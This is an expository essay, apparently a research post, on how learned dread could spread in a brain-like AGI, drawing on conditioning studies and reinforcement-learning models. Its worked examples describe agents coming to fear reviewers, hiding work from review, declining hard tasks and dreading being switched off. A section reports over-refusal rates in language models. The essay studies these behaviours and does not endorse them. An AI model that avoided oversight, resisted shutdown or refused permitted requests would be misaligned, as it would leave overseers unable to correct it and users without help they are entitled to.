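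He also tried removing the rats' fear of the noise by presenting it without shocks. Doing this before he paired the noise with the light prevented blocking, but when he did it afterwards, the rats still didn't fear the light. Similarly, if a company discovered late that its agent feared reviewers and trained that fear away, the agent might then fear neither reviewers nor poor work.

Psychologists disagree about why blocking happens. In Kamin's explanation, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule turns into an equation, an animal learns nothing from a shock it fully expects. Pearce and Hall (1980) contrast this with theories in which the cue loses its effectiveness. The difference could matter to a designer. If only the surprise is missing, one unexpected punishment should be enough for the agent to start associating poor work with punishment at the normal rate. If poor work has lost its effectiveness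 as a cue, the agent may be slow to learn about it even after the punishments become surprising again.

### Overshadowing

One cue can also prevent a response to another when both are new to the animal and presented together. Pavlov reported this effect, called overshadowing, in 1927. When he trained a dog with a strong and a weak signal at once, the weak one produced no response by itself, although it worked well enough when he trained it separately. Kamin doubted this because summaries of the Russian records showed that some of the dogs had already learned about the strong signal in earlier experiments, which would make their results a case of blocking. When he trained inexperienced rats with his light and noise together, every rat showed some fear of each.

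The rule predicts a partial version of the effect. An eye-catching cue keeps an unfair share of the blame only if the agent never sees it apart from the real cause. In Navarro's statement of the rule, each cue has its own learning rate, and two cues that always occur together split the blame in proportion to their rates. Suppose reviewers look only at poor work, and the agent learns about review three times as fast because a review is sudden and obvious. Review then ends up at −0.75 and poor work at −0.25. But if the four situations are equally common, the learning rates affect only how quickly the weights reach −1/3.

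### Mushrooms and car sickness

In animals, which cue gets blamed depends on the kind of punishment, though we have so far assumed that any concept could be blamed for any punishment. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweet water, with lights and noises whenever they drank. Some of the rats then received shocks, and others became ill. As Garcia (1981) recounts, the shocked rats later avoided water accompanied by lights and noises but not sweet water, while the rats that became ill did the opposite.

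Several journals rejected the paper. The researchers had used X-rays to make the rats ill, and one referee complained that nobody knew how punishment by X-ray worked. The team repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste and got the same pattern. Shock made the rats avoid a size, and illness made them avoid a taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a later review, also says that the original experiment lacked important controls, but describes subsequent research that dealt with the problems.

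Byrnes suggests that the Thought Assessor for nausea may receive information about tastes but none about sights and sounds, so it can only learn to predict nausea from tastes. Nausea creates an aversion to what an animal tasted a few hours earlier, which is roughly how long bad food takes to have an effect. Byrnes points to research on neurons in the taste area of the cortex, which stay in a special chemical state for several hours after they fire. When nausea comes, learning can link it to the neurons still in that state.

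A reader commenting on Byrnes's post about AGI motivation gave a childhood example of this. The reader's brother used to like mushrooms. After he ate some at a restaurant and later vomited from car sickness on winding mountain roads, he hated them intensely. This is one family story, but it fits the laboratory results well. The road was the obvious cause of his nausea, and he may well have known that, but a system built to connect nausea with food could link it only to something he had eaten.

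A designer could restrict an agent's credit assignment in the same way. Suppose the Thought Assessor that learns dread receives the agent's concepts about code but none about people or reviews. In the worked example, O then drops out of the sum. Poor work brings punishment half the time, so the weight on poor work settles at −1/2 and review gets no blame.

This is attractive, but it requires someone to separate the two kinds of concept inside a learned world model, where nobody knows in advance what will be stored where. The two kinds may not be separate at all. If the agent learned what counts as poor code mainly from ratings, its concept of poor work may amount to "what reviewers reject". In that case, an agent that learns to fear poor work is still learning to fear oversight. The other drawback, as the brother's mushrooms show, is that a restriction suited to the usual cause of a harm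 guarantees the wrong answer when the cause is unusual.

### Does valence add up?

The worked example assumes that a thought's valence is the sum of its concepts' valences. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes proposes roughly this as a simple model of people. If someone imagines a teddy bear on their bed, the thought's valence combines their feelings about that bear, teddy bears in general, things on the bed and fuzzy things, weighted by what they are paying attention to.

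He describes the combination as both additive and a weighted average, which can give different results. If the agent takes a plain average of the concepts present, the weights in the example still settle at −1/3, but a review of poor work has a valence of only −1/3, the same as a review of good work. The agent would have no reason to prefer being reviewed on good work, so dread would be even less useful to the company.

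Byrnes raises a problem with adding valences. People who dislike something generally like the thought that it is about to end, even though that thought contains the thing they dislike. For an agent that dreads review, the thought "the review is nearly over" ought to be a relief, but simple addition makes it unpleasant. He answers that concepts can be much subtler than single words. The agent could have a separate concept of a review coming to an end, with a positive valence large enough to outweigh the dread.

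One reader was not at all convinced, and objected that Byrnes had met a counterexample by constructing new concepts that happened to fit the model, with little reason to expect that suitable concepts would always exist. The reader said Byrnes hadn't explained how a person comes to have the particular set of concepts that explains their valences. Byrnes replied that the reader had every right to be sceptical, because he had deliberately not justified the claim. If necessary, he would fall back on the weaker claim that valence is approximately linear under some circumstances. He doesn't claim to know the details, and says he wouldn't publish them if he did, because they would do much more to help people build AGI than to make it safe.

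The reader has the stronger argument. A sum over P, O, their joint concept and a constant term can reproduce any pattern of valences across the four situations, so saying that valence is linear over concepts rules out nothing unless we specify which concepts the agent has. For n yes-or-no features, covering every possible pattern takes 2ⁿ − 1 concepts plus the constant, or 1,023 concepts for ten features. No realistic agent would have a separate concept for every combination of circumstances in its work. If it had a concept for the exact combination that brought punishment, the blame could go to that concept. Otherwise, the blame would spread over the parts, as it did with P and O.

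Kamin's rats provide some evidence both for and against the idea that fear is a sum of weights. They learned to fear the light and noise together faster than either alone, as a sum predicts, because two weights were growing at once. But when the untrained light was first added to a noise the rats already feared, their fear weakened, and the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15. If the light's weight was about zero, adding it should have changed nothing. Removing one signal from a familiar pair weakened the fear about as much as adding one to a familiar signal, and Kamin concluded that the fear weakened because the signals differed from what the rats were used to. The effect was small, and bar-pressing is only an indirect measure of valence. Still, an agent that worked this way would dread a review slightly less whenever something about it was unfamiliar, even if the unfamiliar part had no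 valence of its own.

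## How a learned fear spreads to similar things and related concepts

Kamin's rats still feared the noise when an unfamiliar light came on with it. A fear limited to exact copies of the original signal would be of little use, because a danger rarely looks exactly the same twice. Likewise, an AGI's dread of failed software tests would have to extend to failures it had never seen, but it could also extend to things that aren't failures.

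### The generalisation gradient

A learned fear response is usually strongest to the trained cue and weaker to cues that resemble it less. Psychologists call this pattern a generalisation gradient. In *Generalization of fear learning is shaped by inhibitory sensory processing in mice*, mice received mild foot shocks in a chamber that smelled of methyl valerate. Later, in a different chamber, they moved least if it had the same smell, more if it had a chemically similar one, and most if the smell was dissimilar. Mice that had experienced only the shocks, or only the odours, moved the same amount whatever the smell.

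In psychologist Roger Shepard's account, the response falls off roughly exponentially with distance, where distance means how different two things seem to the learner. If the trained cue has a valence of −1, a cue at distance d has

V(d) = −e^(−d/λ)

where λ is the width of the gradient. Suppose a company punishes its agent only for failed tests. For the agent, a failed test in someone else's project is at distance 1, a reviewer's critical comment at distance 2, and a supervisor's routine question at distance 3. (These distances are invented.) With a width of 1, the three have valences of −0.37, −0.14 and −0.05. With a width of 3, they have −0.72, −0.51 and −0.37.

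If answering the supervisor is otherwise worth +0.2, the narrow agent's total is +0.15 and it answers, while the wide agent's total is −0.17 and it drops the idea of answering. Both agents dread a failed test equally, so a company that looked only at their reactions to failed tests couldn't tell them apart.

The shape of the curve is unsettled. *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety* (Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 publications and found 30 studies that fitted either an exponential or a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. The Gaussian version is V(d) = −e^(−d²/2σ²). With both widths set to 1, the two curves cross at distance 2. The Gaussian gives more fear at shorter distances (−0.61 against −0.37 at distance 1) and less at longer ones (−0.01 against −0.05 at distance 3). If the Gaussian is right, less fear would therefore reach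 remote concepts, such as the supervisor's question, which is better for a designer worried about them.

Wide gradients make sense because mistaking a danger for something safe usually does more harm than the opposite mistake (Dunsmoor and Paz, 2015). If retreating reduces an agent's reward by c and the harm would reduce it by L, retreating is the better choice whenever the probability of harm is above c/L. If a punishment is 100 times worse than retreating, the agent should avoid anything with more than a 1% chance of bringing it. Harsher punishment may also widen the gradient. *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* (Verra, Spitzer and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people generalised more when the threat was more intense, although the evidence on more probable threats is inconclusive. A company that doubled the punishment to make its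 agent more careful about tests might also make it more wary of questions.

### Wider gradients in anxious people

Much of the research on people uses a task from Lissek and colleagues. Researchers pair circles of one size with an unpleasant event, but never circles of a very different size, and then show circles of sizes in between. In healthy people, fear drops steeply as the circles become less like the dangerous one. *Generalization of Conditioned Fear and Obsessive-Compulsive Traits* reports that in patients with panic disorder or generalised anxiety disorder, fear declines gradually, in nearly a straight line.

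*A meta-analysis of conditioned fear generalization in anxiety-related disorders* (Cooper, van Dis and colleagues, 2022) combined 16 studies, with 439 people in the anxiety groups and 428 in the comparison groups. Fear spread significantly further in the anxiety groups, and no feature of the samples or methods explained the difference. *Fear one, fear them all* (Fraunfelter, Gerdes and Alpers, 2022) is a second meta-analysis. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* (Reinhart, Hutterer and colleagues, 2026) describes the increase across the two meta-analyses as modest but consistent.

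Stegmann and colleagues cast some doubt on this. They calculated five measures of generalisation for 1,175 healthy people and a separate group of 256, and found no systematic relationship between any of the measures and anxious traits. But the measures were unreliable. Correlations between the first and second halves of the test were only 0.25 to 0.49 for people's ratings of how aroused they felt, and 0.02 to 0.38 for skin conductance, which tracks sweating. Measures this unreliable can't correlate strongly with anything else, so the null result is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests.

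Anxiety did correlate, weakly but in both samples, with a person's average arousal across all the pictures, dangerous or not. *Individual differences in human fear generalization* similarly notes that, in the patient studies, the patients with flatter gradients also reacted more strongly to everything, while patients with social anxiety reacted more strongly overall without having a flatter gradient.

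An agent could therefore come to fear a harmless question because its fear of failure has spread too widely, or because it reacts slightly negatively to everything. A designer could tell these apart by testing the agent on something unrelated to failure, such as the weather. If the agent reacts negatively to that too, narrowing the generalization gradient won't fix the problem.

It is also unclear whether wide generalisation makes people anxious or just accompanies anxiety. Reinhart and colleagues list one study in which wide generalisation predicted students' anxiety six months later, and another in which something similar predicted symptoms of post-traumatic stress after two years. A third study they list found no link with distress over six months. They are now retesting people from earlier experiments after 3 to 12 years.

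The same group had previously found that children aged 8 to 10 generalised fear more than adults did. In a study of people aged 8 to 17, those who were better at telling the stimuli apart generalised less. A young agent with few concepts might overgeneralise for a similar reason, and do so less as it learned finer distinctions.

### Confusion or transferred value

Finer distinctions help only if the agent is confusing one thing with another. Someone bitten by a dog may flinch at a different dog because they think it is the same one, and better eyesight would fix that. But it wouldn't help if they know the dog is different and expect it to bite anyway.

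Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, tried to separate the two. They showed people flower-like shapes, some safe and some dangerous. A dangerous shape was likely to bring an electric shock for the 26 people tested in a laboratory, or a 10-cent loss for the 482 tested online. Participants could escape by pressing a button, but every five presses added one shock or 10-cent loss at the end of the block. Pressing was therefore worthwhile only if a shock or loss was more than 20% likely. The researchers occasionally showed new, harmless shapes. In the laboratory, they adjusted these so that each person could tell them from the dangerous ones about 75% of the time.

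People in the laboratory escaped from about 22% of the new shapes, roughly what confusion alone would produce. The online group escaped from 63%, perhaps partly because the researchers couldn't control the viewing conditions or people's attention. To test whether confusion was the whole explanation, Norbury and colleagues compared three learning models. In the first, people only confused the shapes. The second also let learned value spread from each shape to similar ones, and the third let bad and neutral outcomes spread by different amounts. The third model fitted best in both groups.

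People generalized much more widely from bad outcomes than from neutral ones. The average width was 0.75 for shocks and 0.03 for their absence, and 0.70 for losing money and 0.06 for not losing it. An agent that learned this way might come to dread every reviewer after one punished it, yet conclude from a painless review only that that reviewer was harmless. In the online group, people who generalized more widely from bad outcomes also had somewhat higher trait anxiety (a general tendency to be anxious), though this result only narrowly passed the researchers' threshold for significance.

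Verra and colleagues have newer and more direct evidence on confusion. They played 140 people a scream after some appearances of a medium-spiky flower shape, then asked how likely each of nine shapes, from round to very spiky, was to scream. Someone who merely confuses the shapes should rate a shape the same as the screaming flower when they mistake it for that flower and zero when they don't, while someone who transfers value should give in-between ratings. The transfer model fit better for 85% of the sets of ratings, and the confusion model for 15%. They also attribute the wider generalisation of more anxious participants mainly to transfer. This is hard to reconcile with the null result in Stegmann and colleagues' much larger sample, unless the usual measures are too noisy to detect the connection.

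In about 55% of the sets, the ratings kept rising past the flower that had screamed, towards one end of the range. People expected a scream most from the spikiest or the roundest shape, which had never come with one. Afterwards, 76% of the people who mostly answered this way said they had worried about an even more dangerous flower, compared with 21% of the others. Studies of conditioning have found a milder version called peak shift. If a safe cue lies on one side of a dangerous one, the strongest response shifts slightly towards the other side.

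Shepard's curve can't account for this, because it always peaks at the trained cue. An agent's world model might place a low rating, a cancelled project and being switched off on one scale of how badly things can go. If the agent extrapolated as these people did, it might then dread a cancelled project more than a low rating, and being switched off even more, although a low rating was the worst thing it had experienced. It is a guess that such an agent would represent these events on one scale.

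### Spread by category and meaning

Unlike the shapes in these experiments, most concepts don't vary along a single dimension. *Training discrimination diminishes maladaptive avoidance of innocuous stimuli* distinguishes fear that spreads because things look alike from fear that spreads through their meaning or a symbolic connection. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* gives the example of someone who was once trapped in a lift and becomes afraid of aeroplanes and crowds. All three can be hard to get out of, though they look different. *Predicting Emotional Distress, Based on Acquisition, Extinction, Avoidance, and Generalization Learning* gives an example closer to the student's, in which someone who fails exams starts to feel anxious in class discussions and before a driving test.

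Kesim, Pittig and Wong (2024), in *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization*, cite several laboratory experiments by Dunsmoor and others in which fear spread to members of a category that had never come with a shock. They also describe fear spreading further when it starts with a typical member of the category than with an unusual one. A shock paired with a picture of a robin should thus make someone warier of birds than a shock paired with a picture of a penguin. For an agent, a textbook case of failure might be the worst one to punish first, because the agent's dread would spread most widely from there.

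Fear can also spread between things with no natural connection. Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, used a matching task to teach people two arbitrary categories of four abstract figures each. The researchers then paired one figure with electric shocks. The other three figures in its category also made people sweat and expect a shock, because they had learned to treat the four figures as a group.

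The researchers then repeatedly showed people the figure that had been paired with a shock, this time without the shock. People became less afraid of it and of the rest of its category. Doing the same with a different figure from the category didn't reduce fear of the original one. Safety can therefore spread more widely than Norbury and colleagues' results suggest, at least when people learn it from the thing that was originally paired with the punishment.

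Fear can spread through more of these connections in an agent that thinks abstractly. In *The nature and neurobiology of fear and anxiety* (Grogans et al., 2023), Eliza Bliss-Moreau argues that people group death, climate change and financial crashes with snakes and footsteps in a dark alley as threats, while animals that can't think abstractly probably feel threatened only by concrete things. This follows from her view, which some other contributors don't share, that people construct emotions out of learned concepts.

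### What an agent might connect with failure

Nobody has tested how dread would spread among the concepts of a brain-like AGI, so this part is inference. For an agent that knows a lot about work and people, "failure", "criticism", "correction" and "being switched off" could be close in meaning, even though a red error line in a test log looks nothing like a person reaching for an off switch.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is enough to make a learned fear spread to related thoughts. Suppose that when a project fails, the agent's thought contains three concepts: its work fell short, someone is displeased, and the project won't get finished. The company punishes each failure with a reward of −1. If the weights start at zero and the agent learns about all three concepts equally fast, each weight settles at −1/3. Each concept then adds dread to any other thought that contains it.

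Suppose the company notices that its agent dislikes criticism. The company has reviewers criticise the agent many times without punishment, but still punishes it for failed projects. The first two concepts now appear together without punishment, so their weights rise to zero. The agent still has to predict the punishment for failure, and the only concept left to predict it from is that the project won't get finished.

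| Thought | Concepts it contains | Valence after punished failures | Valence after harmless criticism as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project has failed | Fell short, displeased, unfinished | −1 | −1 |
| A reviewer is criticising my work | Fell short, displeased | −2/3 | 0 |
| A colleague is correcting my work | Fell short | −1/3 | 0 |
| A supervisor is switching me off | Displeased, unfinished | −2/3 | −1 |

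The company has removed the agent's dread of criticism and, with it, the dread of correction. But it has also made the agent dread being switched off as much as failure, without ever punishing it for being switched off. These figures depend entirely on which concepts go into each thought. An agent that thought of being switched off as a routine pause, after which somebody else would finish the project, would not dread it. Still, the example shows that a designer can't remove unwanted dread one concept at a time without checking how each change affects the agent's dread of other things.

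The experiment with abstract figures suggests a second way these concepts could become linked. If a company's software gives failed, corrected and interrupted tasks the same status, and the agent has to handle them all the same way, the agent could learn to treat them as one category. One punishment for a failure might then make it dread interruptions too. Recording the three separately and giving them different consequences would be a simple precaution.

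Richer concepts could also protect the agent. A capable agent would know that corrections usually lead to better work and higher ratings, and the positive valence of a better rating could outweigh the inherited dread. It would also have been corrected many times, so it could learn the valence of correction directly. But it might rarely or never be switched off during training, in which case its valence for being switched off would come mostly from the dread it inherited from related concepts.

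### Over-refusal in language models

Researchers have measured a similar effect in today's language models, although these models aren't brain-like and refusing a request isn't anxiety. Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that sound harmful, which *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) calls over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a request for help killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program. According to the paper, strengthening safety training so that a model refuses more harmful requests can also make it refuse a disproportionate share of those that only sound harmful.

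The spread can be large. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take audio input, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of the harmless but harmful-sounding requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. The rates also changed noticeably with the general instructions the models received beforehand. People would see far fewer refusals in ordinary use, because the test consists of requests chosen to sound harmful.

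A broader study offers some hope that a trained response can be strong without spreading far. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with public weights, none of them a leading model of 2026. On a benchmark of borderline requests, individual models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless ones. How often a model refused harmless requests had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03).

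| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B came close to what a designer would want from dread, responding reliably to real danger and very little to harmless things that resemble it. Airavata-7B refused many requests but was still unsafe.

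The mistakes in this study often look like reactions to surface wording. When someone wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond in case the answer seemed discriminatory. A model that understood the message better should avoid this, and Al Hasan and Biswas found fewer extreme failures in larger models. But larger and newer models mostly kept their family's tendency to refuse too much or too little, which the researchers attribute to the goals that developers set in the later stages of training. They compared only a few generations of each family, and the difference between families in refusing harmless requests was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

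## How fear spreads backwards to earlier events and plans

A fear can also spread to things that come before the punishment, even if they look nothing like it. For example, people can learn to dread a dentist's waiting room. If a company punishes an agent for a failing mark, the agent might likewise come to dread the review where it got the mark, then submitting its work for review, and eventually starting any task that could fail.

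### Temporal-difference learning

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this by itself, because it compares a prediction only with the outcome that immediately follows. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, also counts the value of the next situation as part of the outcome. Its prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward or punishment in the present situation, and V is the learned value of a situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later outcomes count for less. If the next situation is worse than the agent expected, the agent lowers the value of the present one, even before any punishment arrives.

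Suppose the agent starts a task, sends the work for review, goes through the review and gets a failing mark, which brings a punishment of −1. For now, assume it can't quit once it has started. The discount is 0.9, and the agent corrects its whole error each time. After the first failure, it values the failing mark at −1. After the second, it values the review at 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. After the third, it values sending the work at −0.81, and after the fourth, it values starting the task at −0.73. With a lower learning rate, the same values would build up more gradually.

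The discount factor limits how far back fear can spread. With a factor of 0.9, a punishment of −1 that is 100 steps away has a present value of about −0.00003, which is too small to motivate an agent. With a factor of 0.99, the value is −0.37. A designer who wanted dread to keep an agent working for a year would need a factor very close to 1, and the dread would then attach to nearly everything the agent did that year.

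Animals and people learn to fear the predictors of predictors. *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus* describes the usual test, in which researchers first pair one cue with an outcome, then pair a second cue with the first, without the outcome. The second cue still comes to produce a response. In *Early Auditory Event Related Potentials Distinguish Higher-Order From First-Order Aversive Conditioning*, Dhamija, Wong and Gilboa (2022) tested people using tones and an unpleasant burst of white noise. Tones linked to the noise only through other tones increased bodily arousal, measured from the pupils.

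Mahajan and Seymour (2026) note in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that neuroscientists have long associated temporal-difference errors with dopamine, and have since found related signals for punishment in several brain regions. In a closely related proposal, *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (revised 2024), Byrnes suggests that a little extra circuitry can turn a predictor of the next fraction of a second into a predictor of longer-term events, such as a meal within ten minutes.

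A brain-like AGI might learn fear from imagined failures as well as real ones. Mahajan and Seymour describe hybrid systems that use a learned model of the world to generate simulated experience, then train their values on it. Such an agent could imagine a project going wrong several times and come to dread the first step, even if it had never tried the project.

### Why avoidable danger shouldn't spread

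Now the agent has a choice at the review. It can fix the fault the reviewer points out, which brings no punishment and is worth 0, or leave the fault in and get the failing mark. If the agent trusts itself to fix the fault, the review is worth 0, and so is every step that leads to it.

*Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* (Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw, 2020) bases its theory of anxiety on the idea that an agent has little reason to take precautions now against a danger it can reliably avoid later. Cars are dangerous to pedestrians, for example, but someone who reliably obeys the traffic signals gains little extra protection by staying at home. Rewards differ because an agent that can reach a reward later has a reason to move towards it now. In an open grid with one square worth +10 and another worth −10, an agent that trusts its future choices gives a positive value to every square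 except the −10 one, even the squares next to it.

This depends on the escape being reliable. If the agent sometimes fails to fix faults, some dread of the review is accurate, in proportion to how often it fails. Zorowitz and colleagues are interested in agents that expect to fail when they would succeed.

### Pessimistic backups

A backup is the step in which a learner updates the value of one situation from the values of those that follow. The standard version assumes that the agent will take the best action available next. Zorowitz and colleagues use a version from Gaskett (2003) that mixes the best next action with the worst:

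Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [w max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) min Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. The sum runs over the situations s′ that could come next, weighted by their probabilities p, and the maximum and minimum run over the actions a′ available in s′. An agent with w = 1 expects to take the best action every time in future, and an agent with w = 0 expects to take the worst. Mahajan and Seymour write the same rule using a symbol for 1 − w, the weight on the worst action, which is easier to follow in an example.

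Suppose that weight is 0.4, the discount is 0.9, and the agent has a harmless way out, worth 0, at each step. If the failing mark is worth −1, the review is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × −1 = −0.36. The choice point before it is worth 0.4 × 0.9 × −0.36 = −0.13, and the one before that −0.05. Dread shrinks to 36% of its size at each step back, compared with 90% when there was no way out. At a weight of 1 the values return to −0.9, −0.81 and −0.73, so a completely pessimistic agent has as much dread at each step as an agent with no way out.

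This is a model of anxiety because the belief is false. The agent chooses the action with the highest value at each step, so it would fix the fault if it reached the review, but it doesn't expect to fix it. An agent that really did choose the worst action 40% of the time would have the same values, and its dread would be justified. A designer couldn't tell from the values alone which kind of agent they had.

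### How one setting moves the fear

These values are for an agent that gains nothing from working. Suppose instead that starting the task and sending the work for review are each worth +0.2 in themselves, and that declining the task, holding the work back and fixing the fault are worth 0. The agent takes an action only if that action has a higher value than the alternative.

| Weight on the worst next action | Starting the task | Sending it for review | Leaving the fault in |
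|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.38 | +0.20 | −0.90 |
| 0.2 | +0.23 | +0.04 | −0.90 |
| 0.4 | +0.16 | −0.12 | −0.90 |
| 0.8 | −0.12 | −0.45 | −0.90 |

At a weight of 0 or 0.2, the agent starts the task, sends it for review and fixes the fault, so it avoids only the failure itself. At 0.4, it does the work but keeps it from the reviewer. At 0.8, it won't start. Its behavior changes at weights of about 0.25 and 0.66. The company's punishment and the agent's ability to fix the fault are the same in every row.

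An agent won't dread a task it sees no way to fail, however heavily it weighs bad outcomes. A very pessimistic agent might therefore do plenty of easy work but decline everything hard, and a company could mistake this for a lack of ability.

### Which anxious behaviour the model reproduces

In one laboratory task that Zorowitz and colleagues simulated, a player earns a point for each pump of a virtual balloon but loses everything if it bursts. Simulated players who put a weight of 0.4 on the worst action cashed out earlier than players who trusted themselves, and those with a weight of 0.8 cashed out earlier still. More anxious people also cash out earlier. The pessimistic players stopped early because they expected to pump for too long if they continued.

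In another task, the best plan is to accept an initial loss of 70 points that leads to a large gain. Pessimistic agents avoid the loss because they expect to choose badly afterwards and never earn the points back. Other researchers suggest that people behave similarly because they stop thinking about a plan once they find a big loss in it. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that experimenters could distinguish these explanations by changing only what comes after the loss. Pessimists should react to the change, but people who have stopped thinking about the plan shouldn't. For a software agent, the loss might be taking apart a program that works badly in order to rebuild it.

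The model also reproduces the slower responses seen in a game where players collect tokens near a sleeping predator. Players with more tokens have more to lose if the predator wakes, and more anxious players slow down more.

In a grid simulation with a weight of 0.4, negative value gradually spread from the punishing square until the agent expected no reward and stopped acting. Zorowitz and colleagues propose that anxiety can lead to depression in this way. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a milder result from a simulation in which a shock on one tile of the short route to a goal made the agent take a long detour.

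Reproducing known behaviour is fairly weak support for the model, because many theories predict that a fearful enough agent will avoid things. A better test comes from an experiment in which players decide when to flee a predator. The model predicts that anxiety should matter only when the player has later chances to escape, because the bias concerns future choices. More anxious people fled earlier from slow predators, but not from fast ones, which attacked at once. The model also predicts that anxious people should care less than others about keeping their options open, but nobody had tested this when Zorowitz and colleagues published the prediction. They exclude the compulsions of obsessive-compulsive disorder and the memory problems of post-traumatic stress from their account.

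They also say that the pessimism need not be about the agent itself. An agent could expect to choose well and still expect a bad outcome, for example because reviewers fail its work however well it fixes the faults. The dread would spread back in much the same way, but the remedy would be evidence about the reviewers rather than about the agent's own competence.

A designer might install this pessimism on purpose. Mahajan and Seymour class it with worst-case methods for making reinforcement learning safe, and note that its user must specify how pessimistic to be. They describe a general trade-off in which a more cautious agent earns rewards more slowly. In the example above, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 also meant the company went without its review.

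### Intrinsic fear

In 2016, Lipton and colleagues used an explicit setting for how far back fear reaches from a catastrophe. They wanted to stop agents from forgetting catastrophes. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe soon has almost no examples of it left in its training data. A large punishment doesn't solve this, because the agent no longer trains on the moments when it was punished.

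Their agent keeps two extra stores of experience. When a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go into a danger buffer, and earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from the two buffers and rates the danger of each state with a number F between 0 and 1. The agent then learns from the target

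y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. Lipton and colleagues increased λ gradually from zero, because large values trained more stably that way.

The first test was a game with a single hill, where the player earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far. A standard agent learned to stay on the hill, then drifted into always climbing and fell off again. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every fearful agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

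A radius of 5 worked poorly in Cart-Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20. In successful runs, the model often gave warnings between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect these gave the agent a more useful signal than a sudden alarm.

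On three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, the fearful agents earned more points than standard ones. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the standard agent never scored in the time allowed, while the fearful one learned to play. In Seaquest, the fearful agent earned more points but lost lives about as often as the standard agent.

In the company's case, a radius of one step would make only the review dangerous. A radius of two would include sending the work, and a radius of three would include starting the task. Lipton and colleagues prove that fear reduces the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an accurate fear model, the average loss is at most λε, where λ is the fear factor and ε is the largest share of its time that the best policy spends in the danger zone. A good policy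 rarely goes near a cliff edge, but a good software agent goes through reviews all the time. If it spent a fifth of its time in them, a fear factor of 0.5 could make it lose up to 0.1 per step.

The buffers would make this worse. Suppose the agent does ten tasks of 20 steps, each with one review, and one review ends in a failing mark. With a radius of one, the danger buffer contains that one review, and the safe buffer contains the other 199 steps, nine of them reviews. Because half the training examples come from each buffer, a review in the training data is about 22 times as likely to come from the danger buffer as from the safe one. Unless the fear model can distinguish good work from bad, it will learn to rate every review about 96% dangerous, even though only 10% of reviews end in a failing mark. Oversampling danger would therefore teach the agent to fear being checked, though it makes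 sense when catastrophes are rare and avoidable.

### Fear from a warning

An agent with intrinsic fear has to experience a catastrophe before it can fear one. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) tries to avoid this by giving the agent examples of dangerous behaviour in advance. The test environment, Sidewalk, is a simulated space where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and certain moves end the episode with no penalty, so it learns nothing about dying from the ordinary reward.

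The examples are sequences of three moves, 38 that approach the danger and 38 that don't. A memory module, which combines a network that processes image sequences with a store of past examples, learns to tell the two kinds apart. During training, the module compares the agent's latest three views with its stored examples and estimates how closely the agent is repeating the dangerous behaviour. If the estimate passes a threshold, the agent gets a penalty. Because the module responds to the approach, the penalty can arrive before the agent reaches the danger.

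The researchers compared three thresholds with an agent that had no fear and with an earlier method that judged single images. Each figure below is an average over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 150 steps per episode.

| Fear signal | Average steps before the episode ended | Average fear penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 |
| Single images | 60.8 | −29.6 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | −6.2 |
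| Threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | −3.6 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | −9.5 |

When the threshold is low, the fear also spreads by resemblance, because anything loosely similar to the examples is punished. The paper compares this with generalised anxiety disorder, citing a theory that patients store irrelevant features of a threat and so believe they are always at risk. It describes the low-threshold agent as safer but much more limited than the high-threshold agent, which is more willing to take risks and more likely to find the goal.

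The results support this comparison only weakly. According to the text, the low threshold generally gave the longest episodes, but in the results the middle one did, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation around either average. Survival is also a poor measure of success, since an agent that hardly moves can survive a long time. None of the agents learned the task. Their average reward from the environment was 0.001 or less, while a method that started from a known good policy scored 0.769.

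The single-image agent received a small penalty at almost every step, wherever it was. Its best option was to end the episode quickly, so it headed for the danger it was supposed to fear. If a designer lets dread spread over a whole project, the agent might similarly look for the fastest way to end the project, including by failing.

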